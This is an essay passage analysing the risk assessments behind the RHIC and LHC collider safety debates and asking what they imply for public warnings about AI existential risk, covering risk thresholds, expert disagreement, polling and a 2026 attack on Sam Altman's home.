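The errors came to light through Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist whose work CERN had partly funded. In 1999 the theorists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars to limit the chance that RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth. Over its planned ten years, they found, the chance was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the number of people alive:

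2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths.

"Expected" here means an average over many imaginary runs of the experiment. In any real run, either everybody dies or nobody does. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that by the usual principles of risk analysis a gamble with the same average death toll is at least as bad. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's argument is stronger, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on what is at stake as well as on its probability.

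Dar and colleagues also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk of destroying the Earth in each run were at the limit of 1 in 50 million, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed during that time.

Brookhaven's own panel made a worse mistake. The first version of its report said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how this had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon on average, and the Moon's chance of surviving would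 have been e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. The panel removed the claim after Kent complained, but Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the old version in April 2003.

Kent derived a limit for acceptable risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The same standard, applied to an accident that would kill six billion people, gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count too. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser test, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. That sets the limit at about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that the number of people who die anyway would not excuse a factory that killed 10,000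 people a year.

Kent was careful to say that this did not mean RHIC was likely to kill 120 people. The exploding stars supplied only a bound, which is the largest risk that the evidence fails to rule out, and not an estimate of the actual risk. Kent added that if physicists' current understanding is right, the true risk is "precisely zero". CERN's officials may therefore have been giving the correct number, but they had no way to be certain of it.

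### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that certainty is so hard to get. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs to know the chance of a catastrophe overall, which also depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the formula is:

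P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". As an illustration, suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster if it does is 1 in 10,000. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The overall risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were exactly zero. For this reason, Ord and colleagues say that calling a disaster impossible means only that P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, is zero.

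A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is plausible. The argument in the paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance overall. Experts have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

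The chance of disaster if the safety argument contains a mistake is much harder to judge. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. Their example uses 1 in 1,000, which gives a total risk of about 1 in a million. There are good reasons to put the chance of disaster given a mistake far lower for the LHC, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make the machine dangerous. If Giddings and Mangano had got the age of a white dwarf wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions and black holes that were both stable and neutral. Similarly, RHIC had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

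Independent arguments also help. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering three, based on decay, electric charge and white dwarfs, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But the chances are related, since the arguments from decay and charge share much of their physics, and Calogero had warned against multiplying probabilities when a single gap in theory could make them all wrong. The true figure lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and nobody can say where. Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word", and asked for further work by a group that included experts from outside physics.

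### What people hear

The best defence of "zero" is that people misunderstand the alternatives. "A physicist never says never", Kapusta writes, but a physicist's "not plausible" did little to comfort anyone else. People can also misread numbers. Kapusta points out that somebody eventually wins a lottery with odds of 1 in 5 million, whereas RHIC might run forever without endangering the Earth. Calogero similarly distinguishes a die, which comes up two about one time in six, from stable, negatively charged strangelets, which either can exist or cannot. The probability given for strangelets reflects physicists' uncertainty about which is true. People who hear "one in 50 million" may well think the danger is random, like the roll of a die.

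A flat denial also has problems. In April 2008 the physicist Sean Carroll suggested on a blog that the right answer to whether the LHC would destroy the world was simply "no". A commenter on Preposterous Universe's *What Should I Say if Someone Asks Me* (2008) called this patronizing. The commenter argued that any probability multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite, and that a post that stopped at "no" gave the public no benefit to weigh against that loss.

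By September, Carroll (2008) had a fuller answer. *Talking About LHC Safety* recommends starting with the fact that the universe has already done everything the LHC will do, many times over. For anyone who still asks how physicists can be perfectly sure, Carroll uses the analogy of a jar of tomato sauce. Nobody can prove that the jar does not contain a mutant virus that will wipe out humanity, but people open it anyway. The analogy explains well why proof is impossible, but it works less well on fairness, because the cook chooses to open the jar, while nobody asked the people who rang CERN whether to take the risk.

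CERN was right to answer "no" but wrong to instruct people to say "the probability is zero". In ordinary speech, "no" does not claim mathematical certainty, just as a pilot who tells a nervous passenger that the plane won't crash is not lying. "The probability is zero" sounds like the result of a calculation, but nobody had calculated it. Calling the probability "very small" is no better, because it makes a gap in a proof sound like a known danger.

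A better reply would have been: "No. Nature has been making collisions like these for billions of years, and the dense stars that would have caught anything dangerous are still there." The reply needs to mention the stars because the Earth's survival alone does not show that neutral black holes are harmless. If the caller then asked whether CERN was absolutely certain, the honest answer was that science cannot offer absolute certainty about anything, that physicists had looked hard for a way the LHC could do harm and found none, and that the caller could ask a physicist who didn't work for CERN.

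## Does the episode carry over to warnings about AI?

Almost all physicists in 2008 agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether their own work could end in catastrophe, so the comparison needs some care.

Writers who compare the LHC episode with AI nearly always have the debate over collider safety in mind. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late 2023 essay, compares the RHIC safety reports with the debate about AI. A law thesis on existential risk, or risk to humanity's survival, opens with the LHC controversy (Arvidsson, 2023). An article on the Oxford Martin School's website reported that some academics saw lessons in the LHC scare for "more realistic catastrophes", and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on weapons, synthetic biology and AI. The death threats and the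 death in India rarely come up in this literature, and no prominent argument about AI seems to rest on them.

### The argument from failed prophecies

In *Apocalypse Not Now*, a 2013 Project Syndicate column, the physicist Tony Rothman listed the LHC's black holes alongside RHIC's strangelets, the Y2K bug and the Mayan calendar. None of the predicted disasters happened, and Rothman complained that the prophets never answered for their mistakes. He was not writing about AI, but others now reason about it in the same way. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, told a New York Times panel that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

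The trouble is that the Earth's survival is evidence about colliders and nothing else. If the LHC is safe, it is safe whether AI is dangerous or harmless:

P(LHC runs safely | AI is dangerous) = P(LHC runs safely | AI is harmless)

An observation that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true gives nobody a reason to change their mind about it. A longer list of failed prophecies does not help much, because nobody would survive to compile a list that included a correct prediction of human extinction.

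Suppose, though, that all doomsday warnings are alike, so that past ones are a fair guide to the next. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next warning is true at 1/(n + 2) after n false ones in a row. The rule is crude, but no cruder than dismissing a warning because earlier ones were false. After Rothman's four scares, the chance would be one in six. It would take about 10 million false alarms to bring it down to one in 10 million.

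Y2K probably doesn't belong on the list of false alarms. Rothman called it a con or a serious mistake that cost the United States an estimated $300 billion. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, and successful repairs would also have produced a quiet New Year.

A better argument is that false alarms lead people to distrust later warnings. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who moderated Guo's panel, said people were starting to discount AI warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world hadn't ended. Someone with little time to study the subject can reasonably judge a warning by the speaker's record. False alarms also use up scientists' time, and Rothman adds that the LHC lawsuits cost millions of dollars.

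A warning should be judged by the record of the person giving it, however, and not by other people's. Walter Wagner's mistakes about black holes don't count against a computer scientist who warns about AI, and the people whose record improved in 2008 were the mainstream experts. Even a speaker's apparent record can be misleading. In 2008 another physicist claimed that black holes radiate away only half their mass, and Rothman wrote that, if so, black holes made at CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously". Rothman meant that physicists might take them seriously as an interesting phenomenon, but readers thought he was warning of danger.

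AI warnings are most likely to lose public trust when they predict disaster with high confidence and by a deadline. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads two publications from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as saying that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. If that reading is right and the decade passes without either outcome, those who made the prediction will deserve less trust, but someone who put the chance at 5% will not have been refuted.

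### CERN's safety review as a model

A more constructive use of the episode is to ask AI developers for something like the LSAG report. CERN published a detailed argument that its machine was safe, which critics could then check for flaws. It is reasonable to ask this of any organization whose work might endanger everyone, but it is hard to know what AI developers could write in such a report.

The LSAG panel could point to cosmic rays, which had produced similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. There is no comparable natural evidence about computers more capable than humans, and AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk. They are also far from the near-unanimity of the physicists. AI Impacts quotes the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody",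 and the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the total risk of extinction at 10–20%. It also quotes two self-described optimists, who put the risk of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. El Louadi doubts the whole chain of reasoning, from an "intelligence explosion" to a superintelligence with lethal aims.

AI Impacts also collected the few cases in which scientists said how much risk of ending the world they would accept. In the table, expected deaths are the probability times the number of people alive at the time.

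| Case | Figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere: Arthur Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | about 7,000 |
| RHIC: the bound that Dar and colleagues called safe | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| AI: the limit that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he might accept for great enough benefits | 1 in 50 | 160 million |
| AI: median researcher's estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 | 400 to 800 million |

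The last row differs from the others because it gives the risk that researchers think exists, not one they have agreed to accept. It is also an opinion, whereas the RHIC figure came from counting exploding stars. Still, it is at least 2.5 million times the RHIC bound. An AI company writing a report like CERN's would have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument.

The collider episode also had faults that nobody should copy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls the physicists' 1999 assurances about black holes "substantially mistaken". Kent objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen Brookhaven's safety criteria without involving the public or risk-management professionals. He wanted limits on risk settled well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. AI Impacts found few attempts to set such limits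 for AI.

Genetics may offer a closer precedent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would create deadly new germs. Like AI researchers, they had no theory good enough to settle how dangerous the work was. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause on certain experiments, and biologists complied. A conference at Asilomar, California, the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules, which regulators relaxed as evidence of safety built up. Berg said later that most of the committee probably saw little or no risk but "nobody could say zero risk", and that they had overestimated the danger. The biologists had a big advantage over anyone who wants to repeat this with AI, because the US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could make the rules a condition of the money.

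### How low should the bar be?

Even if nobody can calculate the risk, somebody has to decide whether it deserves attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction and asked people to discuss AI's present harms.

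Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, not the LHC. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per flight, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

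For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, and Price treats this as an upper limit for a technology that threatens the species. By the collider critics' standards that is generous. One chance in 10 million of killing eight billion people still means 800 expected deaths. Scaling NASA's target by the number of lives at stake gives a far lower limit:

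(1 / 100,000) × (7 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

For AI, the choice of limit hardly matters, because even the survey's lower figure, 1 in 20, is 500,000 times the higher limit.

Price considers two objections. The first is that the probabilities for AI are guesswork. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough expert judgments, and that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since a person can always invent a disaster big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price grants that this objection is reasonable, and says the answer has to depend on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. He adds that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny.

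Both replies work if the rule is about when to investigate. Read that way, the rule also partly supports the LHC's critics. They were wrong about the physics, but the stakes justified a proper check, and CERN made one. The rule is much weaker as a guide to when to stop a project. Waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA little harm, whereas a long delay to AI might mean more deaths if AI would have found new medicines. Price's rule doesn't account for that loss. Nobody had to weigh the danger of the LHC against the harm of stopping it, because the investigation ended in an answer that nearly all physicists accepted.

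### Who raises the alarm, and when it ends

The people who warned about the LHC were outsiders, and CERN reassured the public, whereas some of the warnings about AI come from the companies building it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story from October, that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

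Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the warnings are a way of avoiding regulation. He points out that tobacco companies asked for more research and the nuclear industry played down accidents, but AI executives talk up a future catastrophe. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the developers can handle what they have made. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 then observed one.

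That last point is damaging, but it doesn't settle what the executives believe. Executives who feared the technology and also feared falling behind their rivals would behave the same way. Those trying to avoid regulation would also be unlikely to ask for it to catch up, though they may hope to shape the rules. A speaker's motive is not evidence about the risk. Many of the people who are worried work at universities, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Price cites.

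Fear of AI may also last longer than fear of the LHC did. The public had a date to fear with the LHC, even if it was the wrong one, and according to James Gillies the fear faded once the machine was running and nothing had happened. AI companies release one system after another, so there is no date after which everyone can relax. A harmless release is good evidence about that system but weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Gradual release gives people a chance to learn from small failures before they face large ones, but it could also keep frightened people afraid for years.

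### Do the warnings themselves do harm?

One possible harm is distraction, a complaint made by Kayser-Bril and in the *Nature* editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do; in the second, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter; and in the third, all of these.

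The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence that the headlines distracted from present harms, since people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, that result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051 against 0.05), and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

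So the paper's title is a little stronger than its data justify. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about what politicians focus on, which a survey of the public cannot test.

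Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, worry about extinction but think that talking about it doesn't work. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They offer three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. This is compatible with the Zurich result, since a headline can persuade people that a danger exists without moving them to act.

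Their test measured how well a message might mobilize people, not how much it upset them. The Zurich experiments didn't measure distress either, and a quarter of a point on a scale of what AI could do is much too small to indicate terror. If most people do avoid thinking about the subject, few of them will worry much about it. But a mild average reaction can still include a few people as distressed as the callers who rang CERN in tears, and a survey of a thousand people can easily miss them.

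Warning about present harms instead may not protect vulnerable people either. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that the public responded strongly to news of suicides linked to chatbots, and they recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Vivid stories about suicide can contribute to further suicides, which guidelines on reporting suicide are meant to prevent.

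Concern about AI is widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and about as many said so of protecting workers. The 64% is not comparable with the New Zealanders who worried about a black hole in 2008, because these questions are about policy, and a person can want AI to slow down because of their job without ever thinking about extinction.

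Violence is rarer but better documented than it was in 2008, when the threats seem to have led to no arrests. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026, and then threatening the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), the federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that local prosecutors added a charge of attempted murder.

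Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, the accused had written of "our impending extinction". Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the FBI cites a document he was carrying as evidence of motive and says it contained threats against Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing in July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and details emerged about the man's mental health. The claims against him are allegations, and it is for the court to establish whether he carried out the attack and why. Even a conviction would not show that warnings about AI generally lead to violence, because a great many people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody.
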